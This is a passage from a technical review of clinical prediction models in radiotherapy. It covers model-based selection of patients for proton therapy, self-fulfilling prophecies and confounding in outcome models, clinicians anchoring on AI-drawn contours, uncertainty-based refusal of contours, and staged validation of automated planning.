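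Ortkamp and colleagues also recommend keeping the conventional dose limits alongside the complication model, but the protection these limits give depends on how the planner enters them. In the study's standard head and neck plans, the 25 Gy limit was a penalty weighted at a tenth of the complication term, so the optimiser could exceed it whenever the predicted benefit was large enough. A hard limit would have kept the dose to the gland at or below 25 Gy, whatever the model predicted.

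## Acting on predicted patient outcomes

A clinic that uses a complication model to choose between treatments needs to know how changing the treatment would change the patient's outcome. A model can predict outcomes accurately and still be wrong about this effect. A margin in millimetres can't correct that error, because the error is in the model's assumptions about what causes the outcome.

### Choosing patients for proton therapy

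Proton therapy usually gives the organs around a head and neck tumour less dose than photon therapy, but it costs more. Dutch clinics use complication models to decide which patients should have it. *National Protocol for Model-Based Selection for Proton Therapy* (Langendijk, Hoebers and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. For each patient, planners make the best photon plan they can and a proton plan. Models then predict, for each plan, the risk of dry mouth, swallowing problems and dependence on a feeding tube six months after treatment. The patient qualifies for proton therapy if the proton plan lowers the predicted risk by enough.

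In the first version of the protocol, the dry mouth model was

S = −1.507 + 0.052 × D + B

risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where D is the mean dose in gray to the parotid gland on the side away from the tumour. B depends on how dry the patient's mouth was before treatment: 0 for not at all, 0.525 for slightly and 1.482 for moderately or severely. Suppose a patient without a dry mouth would receive 30 Gy to this gland with photons and 20 Gy with protons. The predicted risk is 51.3% with photons and 38.5% with protons, a difference of 12.8 percentage points.

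Under thresholds that the Netherlands Society of Radiation Oncology set in 2016, a patient qualifies, as this one does, if protons lower the risk of a moderate or worse complication by at least 10 points, a severe one by 5 or a life-threatening one by 2. If protons lowered the gland dose only to 24 Gy, the risk would fall by 7.8 points, and the patient could qualify only through a second rule. That rule adds up the reductions for two complications of the same grade and requires a total of 15, 7.5 or 3 points, depending on the grade. Langendijk and colleagues call these summed thresholds arbitrary.

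The Dutch health authorities approved the protocol in October 2017, and insurance pays in full for patients who qualify. In an early group of 227 patients, 80 (35%) qualified.

### What a validation study can test

Dalqvist, Rancati and colleagues tested a later version of the dry mouth model on 674 patients in Stockholm (*Validated prediction of xerostomia in a real-world population*, 2025). The model predicted a complication rate of 36.2%, and the observed rate was 30.3%. Its AUC was 0.62, compared with 0.72 in the Dutch patients used to build it. Risk rose slightly more steeply with dose than the model predicted.

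The comparison was imperfect because doctors graded dry mouth in Stockholm, while the Dutch patients had rated their own. Most Stockholm records also didn't show whether the patient had dry mouth before treatment, so the investigators assumed there was none. That assumption lowers the predictions, so complete records would probably have widened the gap between the predicted and observed rates.

Even a perfect match between predicted and observed risk would not have tested the predicted reduction with protons, because these patients all had photon treatment. That prediction assumes the coefficient of 0.052 is entirely the effect of dose. Suppose half of it reflects tumour size, because large tumours lead to both high gland doses and dry mouth. The model would predict just as well for patients treated with photons. But lowering the gland dose from 30 to 20 Gy would reduce the risk by 6.5 points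 instead of 12.8, and the patient should not have qualified for protons.

### Why past treatment can mislead a model

Doctors choose doses partly according to each patient's symptoms and anatomy, which can bias a model's estimate of the effect of dose. If planners take extra care to spare the salivary glands of patients who already have a dry mouth, low doses will go with high complication rates, and a model that does not include the earlier symptoms will estimate that a higher dose is protective. Anatomy can produce the same error. A tumour on the left usually means a high dose to the left parotid and a low dose to the right one, which keeps producing saliva. A model fitted to few patients may then estimate that the high left dose lowers the risk. Either mechanism could explain the faulty model in the previous section, in which more dose to the left parotid lowered the predicted risk.

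Optimisation adds a second problem because it produces dose patterns absent from the data. The original Dutch swallowing model used the doses to a muscle at the top of the throat and to the upper part of the larynx. Planners in Groningen used the model to lower both doses in later patients. When Langendijk and colleagues refitted the model to those patients, the estimated effect of the larynx dose fell to almost zero, although the predicted and observed complication rates still agreed well overall. The larynx dose may never have caused swallowing problems, or the lower doses may have varied too little for its effect to be measured.

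Without the larynx dose, the model would have included only the dose to one small muscle. An optimiser could then have met the model's goal by moving dose into the mouth, and other studies link mouth dose to swallowing problems. The working group added the mouth dose to the model. In past patients, the mouth and muscle doses rose and fell together so closely that the group could not separate their effects, so it gave both the same weight, 0.024 per gray. An optimiser therefore cannot improve the prediction by moving a gray from one to the other.

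### Whether the predicted benefits appeared

Two randomised trials published in 2026 compared protons with photons for throat cancer, and their results differ. In *Proton beam therapy for oropharyngeal cancer (TORPEdO)*, Thomson, Price and colleagues randomly assigned 205 patients in the United Kingdom to one of the two treatments. After 12 months, 2% of each group depended on a feeding tube. Physical quality-of-life scores averaged 78.3 with protons and 77.1 with photons, a difference that chance could easily explain. Severe weight loss affected 18% of the proton group and 6% of the photon group, but the combined result for weight loss and feeding tubes was not statistically significant.

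*Proton versus photon radiotherapy for patients with oropharyngeal cancer in the USA* (2026) reports a trial of 440 patients. Feeding-tube dependence was 26.8% with protons and 40.2% with photons, and severe swallowing problems and dry mouth were also less common with protons. Five-year survival was 90.9% with protons and 81.0% with photons. However, the side-effect figures compare only the 72% of the proton group and 62% of the photon group who received their assigned treatment, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the patients being compared are alike. Lebow and Shih (2026), in *Evolving role of proton therapy in contemporary oncology*, attribute most of the switching between treatments to insurance coverage.

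Timing may explain part of the disagreement. In the British trial, 50% of the proton group and 72% of the photon group had severe side effects from radiotherapy, according to CancerNetwork's *Intensity Modulated Radiation, Proton Therapy Show Similar OPSCC Outcomes*. Most early side effects had healed by 12 months, when the investigators measured the main outcomes. Lebow and Shih conclude that protons reduce early side effects but that any late benefit is less clear. The Dutch models predict complications at six months, between the early and late periods.

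Photon treatment has also improved. David Thomson, who presented the British trial, said modern photon treatment did better than the investigators had expected (The ASCO Post, *Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy vs Proton Therapy for Oropharyngeal Cancer*). If only 2% of photon patients need a feeding tube, protons cannot lower that risk by the 5 percentage points the Dutch rule requires. A model fitted to older photon plans can still predict a reduction that large.

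Neither trial chose patients by their predicted benefit. The closest test so far is a subgroup of the British trial. Ryckman's commentary on that trial, *A New Article Published About TORPEdO*, notes that 51% of the patients met the Dutch criteria and that their quality of life did not differ between treatments either. This counts against a large late benefit, but the subgroup had only about 105 patients. If protons lowered a complication rate from 45% to 35%, the difference would be about one standard error in a group that size, so the trial could easily have missed it.

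### Predictions that make themselves come true

The Dutch rule compares predictions for two treatments, but many clinical rules use a single prediction of how the patient will do, which can be much more dangerous.

Suppose a clinic treats everyone with a certain advanced cancer. Half of the patients have fast-growing tumours, and 50% of them survive for six months with treatment and 30% without it. The other half have slow-growing tumours, and 80% of them survive for six months either way. A model trained on the clinic's records correctly predicts these survival rates of 50% and 80% for the treated patients. To avoid futile treatment, the clinic then withholds it from anyone whose predicted survival is below 60%. The second row of the table shows the result. The third row shows a clinic that instead uses the model to give patients with fast-growing tumours an additional drug, which raises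 their survival to 70%.

| Policy | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, slow-growing | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 50% | 80% | 65% | 0.66 |
| Withhold treatment below 60% | 30% | 80% | 55% | 0.75 |
| Add a drug for fast-growing tumours | 70% | 80% | 75% | 0.57 |

The harmful rule lowers survival in the first group by 20 points, but it raises the model's AUC because it widens the survival gap between the groups. The helpful rule narrows the gap and lowers the AUC. A clinic that judged the model by its AUC after introducing it would keep the harmful rule and abandon the helpful one.

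The records contain only treated patients, so the model predicts survival with treatment. The decision should depend on how much treatment improves survival, which is 20 points for fast-growing tumours and zero for slow-growing ones. Because the clinic relies on the predictions instead, it withholds treatment from the only patients who benefit.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, analyse this problem with a similar example, in which fast-growing tumours respond better to palliative radiotherapy. They assume that a clinic has treated everyone alike and then starts to treat according to one yes-or-no feature. If the treatment never does harm, and the clinic gives it only to patients with a good predicted outcome, they prove that the AUC cannot fall. In their simulations with ordinary effect sizes,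 it sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. Whether a rising AUC is good or bad news depends on what the clinic did before and on whether it treats the patients with the best or the worst outlook.

Calibration is more informative. In the example, the model predicts 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and the clinic observes 30%, which should prompt concern. But a common response to poor calibration is to refit the model. The new version would predict 30%, matching the observed survival, and would seem to justify withholding treatment even more strongly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, under the same assumptions, that a model well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for the decision, because the outcomes in each group have not changed.

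### A model known to be wrong: the factor of 1.1

Proton planning relies on another prediction about outcomes. A gray of protons does slightly more biological damage than a gray of photons, so planners multiply the proton dose by a fixed factor of 1.1, the relative biological effectiveness, and count a physical dose of 54.5 Gy as 60 Gy. The true factor varies and is higher near the end of the protons' path, where they slow down and deposit more energy per micrometre (linear energy transfer, or LET).

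The fixed factor of 1.1 also affects who qualifies for protons. *A Decision Support Tool to Optimize Selection* used it for the plans of 151 Dutch patients. In the first example above, the proton plan gave the gland 20 Gy, including this factor. If the true factor in the gland were 1.3, the effective dose would be 23.6 Gy. The predicted benefit would fall from 12.8 to 8.2 points, and the patient would not qualify on dry mouth alone.

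Planners protect patients mainly by controlling where protons stop. They avoid beams that would end just in front of a critical organ, and they use several directions so that the beams do not all end in the same place. For prostate cancer, two opposed beams through the hips keep the beam ends away from the rectum. In *Proton versus photon therapy for high-risk prostate cancer with dose escalation*, a study of ten patients, planners added a beam from behind and barred the software from placing protons around the rectum. They did this because the rectum moves, but such a limit also guards against a wrong biological factor. After early reports of brainstem injury, clinics adopted stricter dose limits for the brainstem. Lebow and Shih credit these limits and better planning with easing many of the concerns.

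A newer approach tries to predict the damage directly. Some patients develop small brain lesions after proton treatment for low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. The lesions tend to appear where LET is high and near the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Ortkamp, Sallem and colleagues (2026), in *Direct optimization of the probability of lesion origin in proton treatment planning*, put a model of this risk, fitted to 110 patients, into the optimiser. For each voxel,

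S = −26.3 + 0.19d + 0.018dL + 1.19b

where d is the dose in gray, L is the LET in keV per micrometre, and b is 1 within 4 mm of a ventricle and 0 elsewhere. The same S-shaped formula as for dry mouth converts S into a probability that a lesion starts there. At 50 Gy, raising the LET from 3 to 6 multiplies the odds by about 15. The fixed factor of 1.1 would treat the two voxels as identical.

In one sample patient, the optimiser lowered the predicted risk with almost no change in the dose to the target. This demonstrates the software, but nobody knows whether the patient would have had fewer lesions. The model's AUC of 0.94 is inflated because most of the brain's voxels are far from the high-dose region and easy to classify. LET is highest at the beam's edge, so its estimated effect may be partly due to location. A randomised phase II trial is testing an earlier strategy based on the same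 model, in which planners reduce the risk without optimising the model directly.

### What would justify acting on such a model

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial that compares patients' outcomes under model-guided care and usual care. In the invented clinic, survival would be 55% with the withholding rule and 65% without it. A trial with about 370 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

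The Danish trial DAHANCA 35 tests model-based selection more directly than the two completed trials. *Considerations for study design in the DAHANCA 35 trial* (Friborg, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to enrol about 550 patients with a predicted risk reduction of at least 5 percentage points and treat two-thirds of them with protons. The main outcomes are the complications the models predict, measured at six months, the same time point the models use. The investigators also balance the two treatment groups by size of predicted benefit. If the models are right, patients with the largest predicted benefit should gain most. The trial cannot show whether the models wrongly exclude patients, because it does not enrol those below the threshold.

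Preparations for the trial revealed another reason that predicted benefits can be too high. *Evaluation of decentralised model-based selection of head and neck cancer patients*, by Hansen, Jensen and colleagues, compared local hospitals' plans for 63 patients with the plans that the proton centre made for treatment. The local plans overestimated the benefit, and only 38 of the final plans reached the 5-point threshold. Choosing patients for their large predicted benefits favours overestimates, just as choosing the best-looking of ten plans does. In the pilot study, 62 proton patients had more severe skin and mouth reactions at the end of treatment than 124 matched photon patients (Nowicka-Matus, Friborg and colleagues, *Acute toxicities in proton therapy for head and neck cancer*, 2024). The selection models do not cover these reactions, which had healed two months later.

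Without a trial, investigators can estimate a treatment's effect from records if they state their assumptions. They must have measured everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and similar patients must have received each treatment. The invented clinic's records fail the second condition because nobody went untreated, so no analysis of them could reveal the 30% survival rate.

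Dutch centres use a related method, comparing the outcomes of patients treated with protons against the model's predictions for photons, which stand in for a control group. Langendijk and colleagues estimated that about 400 patients would be enough to confirm the predicted reduction. Choi, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Missing confounding information in counterfactual prediction models*, examined when this comparison is biased. A predictor missing from the model biases the result only if it is also linked to who receives protons. For example, if smokers have more complications and are less willing to travel to a proton centre, a model without smoking would make protons look better than they are.

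One argument for acting on predictions before a trial reports is the delay. The American trial took more than eight years to enrol its patients, and photon treatment improved in the meantime. Friborg and colleagues add that a trial in unselected patients may find no average benefit even if some of them do benefit. Model-based selection also gives every patient with a large predicted benefit access to protons, and assigns no one to photons at random. The approach has some causal basis, since high doses to the salivary glands cause dry mouth.

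Friborg and colleagues also set out the objection that the approach relies heavily on models built mainly from patients treated with photons, and these models may not hold in other populations. Without an unbiased comparison group, clinics may also miss effects that nobody thought to model. The severe weight loss in the British trial may be such an effect, or it may be due to chance.

The amount of evidence a clinic needs before acting on a prediction should depend on how much harm a wrong one could do. The Dutch rule chooses between two established treatments with similar tumour control, so a mistaken referral mainly means extra expense and travel, and perhaps some unexpected side effects. It is therefore reasonable to act on the models while recording every outcome, although the British results weaken the case for a lasting benefit. A rule that withholds an effective treatment because the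 predicted outcome is poor can cause deaths, and good accuracy on past patients does not justify it.

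## Checking, correcting and refusing at the moment of use

A clinic may wait years to find out whether a predicted complication rate was right, but it can locate a patient's prostate a few minutes before each dose. Staff can then correct the plan, hold the beam or refuse to use a prediction. Each of these steps removes some errors, and the margin still has to cover the rest.

### Imaging and shifting

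In ordinary image-guided treatment, staff measure the day's shift on a cone-beam CT, a quick scan of the patient on the treatment table, and move the table to correct it. Some tables can also tilt.

This correction works best where the anatomy is rigid. *Analysis of the impact of rotation error on PTV margins* (2025) measured the errors left after it in 161 patients with brain tumours. Σ was 0.4 to 0.5 mm and σ was 0.5 to 0.6 mm, depending on the axis, so a margin of less than 2 mm was enough to cover position errors.

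One shift cannot align two targets that move separately. If staff line up the prostate, the lymph nodes, which stay close to the pelvic bones, may be out of place. *Investigating Setup Error Differences between Conventional and Ultra‐Hypofractionated Whole Pelvis Radiation Therapy* reports calculated margins of about 1 mm sideways for both targets. In the other directions, the prostate needed 3 to 4 mm and the nodes 4 to 6 mm.

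### Planning again on the day

Online adaptive treatment also deals with changes of shape, which moving the table cannot correct. Software outlines the organs on the day's image and carries the target over from the planning scan, and staff correct the result before the optimiser makes a new plan.

In *Daily artificial intelligence-assisted adaptive small margin radiotherapy during trimodal therapy*, Blumenfeld, Levy and colleagues (2026) compared new and stored plans in 740 sessions for 37 bladder cancer patients. They counted coverage as inadequate if less than 98% of the CTV received 98% of the dose:

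| Stored plan's margin | Stored plan inadequate | New plan inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Small (5 to 10 mm) | 22% of 520 sessions | 1% |
| Large (8 to 15 mm) | 14% of 220 sessions | None |

The new plans always had small margins. They reduced the volume of rectum receiving the full dose by 92% compared with the large-margin stored plans, but increased it by 55% (only half a percentage point in absolute terms) compared with the small-margin stored plans. The benefit to the rectum therefore came from the smaller margin that re-planning made possible.

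These figures probably make the new plans look better than they are, because the software evaluated both plans on the contours it had just used to optimise the new one. If those contours were wrong, the new plan would still appear to cover the target.

Re-planning also takes time, during which the bladder fills. The median session lasted 19 minutes from the first scan to the end of treatment. *Best Practice* (Ray, Harms and colleagues, 2026), a guide to one CT-based system, reports that some adaptive sessions keep patients on the table for up to 100 minutes. Staff can take a second scan just before treatment and shift the table, but they cannot change the contours without restarting the session.

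### Stopping the beam

Movement during the session requires a check that runs while the beam is on. In *Influence of gating and drift correction on prostate cancer treatment margins*, Sijtsema, Grimbergen and colleagues (2026) describe how a hospital in Utrecht did this for 93 men, treated in five sessions each. An MRI scanner built into the treatment machine takes an image every two seconds. If the prostate is 3 mm or more out of place in any direction, the machine pauses the beam. If its average position over about a minute is off by 2.5 mm or more, staff pause the beam and shift the dose to match.

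About nine in ten men needed at least one such shift. Each shift took about a minute, and the beam was on for 97% of the delivery time on average. The prostate's remaining movement had a Σ of 0.4 mm and a σ of 0.5 to 0.9 mm. The calculated margin was 1.2 mm sideways and 2.3 mm in the other two directions. The 2.3 mm would have been 1.5 mm without the allowance for rotation, which the system does not correct.

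*Magnetic Resonance Guided Radiation Therapy (MRgRT) Prostate Motion and Margins* calculated margins of 1.7 mm sideways and 3.2 to 3.3 mm in the other directions to cover prostate movement while staff adapted the plan.

### Returning to the stored plan

A daily plan may exceed an organ's dose limit, or the software may fail to produce one. Ray and colleagues recommend using standard margins for the stored plan and smaller margins only for the daily plans. If a daily plan fails, staff can then use the stored plan, which is the treatment the patient would have had without re-planning.

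The rule for switching from the original plan to a new one should be explicit. In *Integration of AI-Based Synthetic CT Generation and Auto-Segmentation for CBCT-Guided Adaptive Radiotherapy* (2026), a feasibility study in prostate cancer, staff kept the original plan unless target coverage fell below 90% or an organ exceeded its dose limit by more than 10%. Any new plan had to pass an independent dose check.

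How often staff use the stored plan varies. They used it in 3% of sessions in the bladder study. In *Moderately Hypofractionated Online Adaptive Radiotherapy for Cervical Cancer* (2026), they used it in three of 510 sessions, once each because of poor bowel preparation, poor target coverage and excessive organ doses. In lung cancer, *Are treatment plans optimized on the basis of acuros XB dose calculation* reports that they used it in about 30% of 91 sessions.

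The stored plan is not always safe, since even the large-margin plans in the bladder study often fell short. But an occasional poor session does limited harm in a 20-session course, because it affects only a twentieth of the dose. This table summarises the four steps:

| Step | Error it removes | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Image the patient and shift the table | The day's position error | Changes of shape, organs that move separately, contouring errors |
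| Plan again on the day's image | Changes of shape since the planning scan | Errors in the day's contours, movement after the image |
| Hold the beam or shift the dose | Drift and large movements during the session | Small movements, rotation, contouring errors |
| Return to the stored plan | Faults in the new plan | Anything outside the stored plan's margin |

### How well people correct a machine's contours

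None of these steps removes contouring errors, so clinics rely on people to find them. A reviewer who starts from a machine's contour may stay too close to it, a bias psychologists call anchoring.

In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) chose 13 patches on the surfaces of bladder cancer targets where two algorithms that transfer the target to a new image disagreed by more than 5 mm. Thirteen physicians corrected both versions in separate sessions, in random order and without knowing which algorithm had drawn each one.

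Physicians' corrections left an average of 70% of the original error. The best physician left 43%, and one left essentially all of it. Physicians with less than two years' experience left somewhat more than the others. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the version that started out worse was still worse after correction.

This is strong evidence of anchoring, because the same physician corrected the same anatomy from both starting points. The 70% figure may not hold elsewhere, since the investigators chose places with large errors and used cone-beam CT at a single hospital.

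Defenders of machine contours reply that these contours make doctors more consistent. In *Time efficiency, geometric accuracy, and clinical impact of AI-assisted contouring*, Søbstad, Sulen and colleagues (2025) asked 11 dosimetrists, the staff who draw organs and make plans, to outline organs at risk in 20 head and neck patients. When the dosimetrists edited machine contours instead of starting from scratch, the spread of their results fell by 36% to 50%, depending on the measure, and the median time fell from 55 to 17 minutes. Accuracy did not fall for these organs, as the average Dice score against a reference contour was 0.86 with machine contours and 0.85 without them.

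Oncologists who edit machine contours of a target may keep some of the machine's errors. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) found that the Dice score between two oncologists' prostate contours rose from 0.78 when they drew them manually to 0.89 when they edited machine contours. But the edited contours matched a consensus reference less well than the manual ones, scoring 0.81 and 0.80 compared with 0.85 and 0.83. The machine's contours alone scored 0.74. The oncologists agreed more with each other partly because they had kept some of the same errors.

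Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have judged the contours good enough not to spend more time on them. This is plausible, because many edits have little effect on the dose (van Aalst, Janssen and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting the dosimetric impact of local manual adjustments*). But it would not explain why the physicians in the bladder study left most of the error in place, since they were trying to match a known shape.

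Wrong machine advice can also lead reviewers to abandon correct answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, wrong advice reversed a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, while correct advice fixed a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make the reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. That effect matters for online adaptive treatment, where the patient waits on the table during the review.

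*ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations for radiologists, warns that reviewers may be relying too much on a model if it has not changed but their final contours increasingly agree with its contours and they spend less time editing.

### Showing reviewers where the model is uncertain

One proposed remedy is an uncertainty map, which colours each voxel by how much the outputs of several versions of a network differ there. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) tested such maps in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation*, a Swedish study of 35 men with prostate cancer. Four oncologists with 7 to 18 years of experience corrected a network's contours of the prostate and rectum. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original contours again with the map on the screen.

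Three of the oncologists were faster with the map, by 14% to 33%, or about one to two minutes per patient. The fourth only estimated the time, giving seven minutes for both rounds. In the prostate, the oncologists changed half as many voxels in low-uncertainty areas with the map as without it. The map's main effect was to discourage edits in these areas, although the investigators had expected it to draw attention to the uncertain ones. There was no clear pattern for the rectum.

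The time saving is weak evidence for the map, because every oncologist used it in the second round and may have been faster through practice. Maruccio, Simões and colleagues (2026) found a practice effect in *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation*, in which six clinicians edited contours for ten patients with and without maps. The maps did not change the time or the amount of editing, but both fell in the second session. The clinicians said they had little trust in the maps and used them mainly to confirm their own decisions.

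Rogowski and colleagues also did not measure whether the edited contours were closer to the truth. The network's contours were good, so many of the skipped edits may have been unnecessary. But if the network had made a confident mistake, skipping the edit would have left it in place.

*Potential of semi-automated uncertainty-guided segmentation to reduce editing effort* (Eek, van Aalst and colleagues, 2026) simulated a perfect reviewer who follows the uncertainty map during online adaptive treatment. Replacing only the most uncertain voxels with the correct answer in ten prostate patients raised Dice from 0.80 to 0.87 and removed about half of the error in the target dose. The rest of the error came from voxels where the network was less uncertain, which such a reviewer would not have corrected.

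### Refusing unusual cases

A clinic can also use the uncertainty to refuse a contour. It needs an uncertainty score for each case, a threshold above which staff do not use the contour, and a defined fallback, such as drawing the contour by hand.

The score has to separate unusual cases from ordinary ones. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* (van Lente, 2025) reports perfect separation between prostate patients and ten healthy volunteers, but the test was easy because the volunteers had a different type of MRI scan. Subtler differences are harder to detect. The ESTRO report on the Groningen metal artefact work gives an AUC of 0.82 for the network trained with artefacts and 0.89 for the one trained without them, based on ten scans of each kind.

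Suppose a network draws 1,000 contours and 50 of them are bad enough to harm the plan. The table assumes normally distributed scores with an AUC of about 0.89. An ordinary review takes 5 minutes, and a flagged contour takes 15 minutes more.

| Good contours flagged | Bad contours flagged | Bad contours not flagged | Good contours held up | Extra review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 31 | 19 | 11% |
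| 10% | 34 | 16 | 95 | 39% |
| 30% | 44 | 6 | 285 | 99% |

With the middle threshold, about one in four flagged contours is bad. If the network improves and only 10 of the 1,000 contours are bad, the same threshold flags about 7 bad contours and 99 good ones, so staff may stop taking the flags seriously. Rare failures are realistic. Temple and Rowbottom, in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, describe the rate of gross failures in head and neck organs as extremely low and suggest that people may soon not need to inspect every contour.

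If the clinic stopped reviewing unflagged contours, the middle threshold would save 73 hours of ordinary review, but 16 bad contours would go straight into treatment plans. If staff kept reviewing them and caught 60%, about six would get through. If the absence of a flag made reviewers less careful and they caught only 30%, about 11 would.

A clinic can choose the threshold by deciding how many failures it will tolerate. For instance, *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications* (Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero, 2026) defines a bad contour as one with a Dice below 0.7, then looks for the threshold that accepts the most good contours while keeping accepted bad ones to at most 5% of all cases. In its example from abdominal scans, the software accepts at least 27% of cases as good and sends up to 68% for review.

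The 5% is a share of all cases, including those that people review. If 27% of all cases are good contours that skip review and 5% are bad ones that skip it, 5 in every 32 unreviewed contours, or 16%, are bad. The clinic should therefore also limit the share of failures among unreviewed contours. For pancreatic tumours, most of the methods that Rimez and colleagues tested accepted fewer good contours than the failures they were allowed, so they were no use for skipping review.

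Refusing based on a patient's known features can be simpler than using a score. Ray and colleagues found that their system's network drew the liver poorly in patients with fluid in the abdomen. For these patients, they set the system in advance to adapt the liver contour from the planning scan instead. A rule like this covers every patient with the known feature, but it only works for problems that staff have already noticed.

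### Errors the model is confident about

An uncertainty score stays low when every version of the network makes the same mistake with high confidence. Ray and colleagues describe a patient with a large cyst beside the bladder, which the network labelled as part of the bladder. A cyst is full of fluid and has a clear edge, much like a bladder. If no patient in the training data had such a cyst, every version might label it as bladder with a probability near 1, and the score would be close to zero.

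Lowering the threshold would not help much, because the cyst would score no higher than thousands of correct contours. The clinic needs a check that does not depend on the same network's uncertainty score. Staff can compare the bladder's volume with its volume on the planning scan, or count the slices a contour spans from a bony landmark, as Ray and colleagues suggest for daily contours.

### When a check justifies a smaller margin

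The margin formula contains only Σ and σ, so a check justifies a smaller margin only if a clinic has measured a fall in one of them with the check in place. Reviewing contours, for example, does not always reduce error. Suppose an algorithm's contouring error has a standard deviation of 2 mm and reviewers leave 70% of each error on average, or 1.4 mm. In the bladder study, the physicians' corrections also varied around their average by 2.0 mm. Together these give an error of 2.4 mm, so review would have made the contours slightly less accurate overall. The variation is probably smaller where the anatomy is clearer, but a clinic has to measure it to know.

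Flagging and correcting unusual cases reduces the margin modestly. In the earlier example, the 5% of patients who were unusual had a contouring error of 6 mm, the rest had 1.5 mm, and the margin for systematic shifts was 7.3 mm. If the clinic caught 68% of the unusual patients and redrew their contours as accurately as the rest, Σ would fall from 2.9 to 2.7 mm and the margin to 6.8 mm. The flagged patients would be much better off, but the chance that the margin covered the unusual patients the flag missed would fall from 28% to 23%.

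The Utrecht hospital now uses a 2 mm margin in all directions, based on errors measured with the beam-hold and the shifts operating. A clinic without those corrections could not rely on this margin, as with the 2 mm margin in the MIRAGE trial. The calculation also leaves out contouring error. Sijtsema and colleagues argue that observers at their hospital differ very little, and that redrawing the contours daily makes most of the remaining error random.

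With the correction for five sessions, the Utrecht figures give a front–back margin of 2.5 mm. An additional 1.5 mm contouring error would raise the margin to 3.5 mm if the error were entirely random, and to 4.6 mm if it were the same at every session. Anchoring makes the second case more likely, because reviewers may leave most of the algorithm's daily mistake in place. A clinic could test this by having an observer redraw the target from scratch for several sessions per patient and checking whether the differences from the treated contours keep the same sign.

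## Testing the whole procedure before and after release

The dose a patient receives depends on the network, the optimiser and the staff, so a clinic has to test the whole decision procedure as well as its parts. Investigators usually test the procedure in stages, from tests on old scans to studies that follow patients for years. A good result at one stage may not be repeated at the next.

| Stage | What investigators measure | What can still go wrong |
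|---|---|---|
| Prediction | How close the model's contours or doses are to a reference | Small errors may lie where they change the dose most |
| Dose | How much the errors change the dose to the real anatomy | The plan may have faults that the dose figures miss |
| Decision | Whether experts accept the plan, or prefer it to the usual one | Staff may choose differently when they treat real patients |
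| Use | What staff do with the predictions in routine treatment | Harm may appear only years later |
| Outcome | Tumour control and side effects | Rare harms may need more patients than the study had |

### From contouring errors to dose

*Large-scale dose evaluation of deep learning organ contours in head-and-neck radiotherapy* (Mody, Huiskes and colleagues, 2024) measured how contouring errors affected the dose in 100 throat cancer patients in Leiden, 70 with photon plans and 30 with proton plans. A commercial network outlined eight organs, including the salivary glands, the spinal cord and the jaw. A script then made two new plans for each patient with the beam settings and priorities of the original clinical plan, one using the manual organ contours and the other using the network's uncorrected contours. The researchers evaluated both doses on the manual contours, because a plan tends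 to look good on the contours used to optimise it.

The automatic contours changed the organ doses by a median of 2.0% in photon plans and 2.6% in proton plans, or about half a gray. The predicted risks of dry mouth and swallowing problems changed by a median of at most 0.3 percentage points. Some of the dose change comes from re-planning itself. When the script used the manual contours, its plans still differed from the original clinical plans by 1.0% for photons and 1.5% for protons.

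Accuracy scores were a poor guide to these dose changes. The median Dice score was at least 0.78 for five of the eight organs and lower for the others, partly because Leiden follows different conventions, such as sometimes outlining only the lower part of the brainstem. The rank correlation between Dice score and dose change, which can range from −1 to 1, was between −0.17 and −0.43 for the salivary glands and mouth, so better contours went with somewhat smaller dose changes. For the brainstem and spinal cord, it was between −0.11 and 0.11. A contouring error has little effect where the dose is low or uniform and a much larger effect where the dose falls steeply.

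The organ contours also affected tumour coverage, because the optimiser trades coverage against sparing the organs. Among photon plans, 76% of those made from manual contours and 60% of those made from automatic contours met the coverage goal for the lower-dose PTV. Most of the others missed it narrowly, and 96% and 93% would have met a goal half a percentage point lower.

These results are reassuring about the typical patient, but a safety claim depends on the worst cases, and a median reveals little about them. The Leiden test also used manual contours for the targets, where contouring errors can do the most harm. *Inverse treatment planning using deep learning-based organs at risk in radiotherapy* (2026) prospectively studied 25 head and neck patients and found an average difference in target dose below 1 Gy. One patient had an outlying dose to the spinal cord, which the investigators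 judged harmless. A study of 25 patients is too small to estimate how often a harmful outlier would occur.

### Expert review of finished plans

The ARCHERY study is the largest test so far of a system that both contours and plans. In the study, the Radiotherapy Planning Assistant from MD Anderson used ordinary planning scans to make plans for more than 1,000 patients with cervical, prostate or head and neck cancer in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia. The hospitals treated everyone with their own plans and did not see the automatic ones.

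Under the *ARCHERY* study protocol (Aggarwal, Court and colleagues, 2023), two experienced oncologists scored each set of contours independently, and a third settled disagreements. Software checked each plan against the dose limits. Any plan that broke a limit went to two reviewers, who could excuse it for a good reason, such as a very large tumour. A plan was acceptable only if it passed on both contours and dose.

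The investigators planned for 330 patients with each cancer. If the true acceptance rate were 95%, this sample size would give a 90% chance that the lower end of the confidence interval was above 90%. They wrote that clinicians would probably not accept a rate of 80%, for example.

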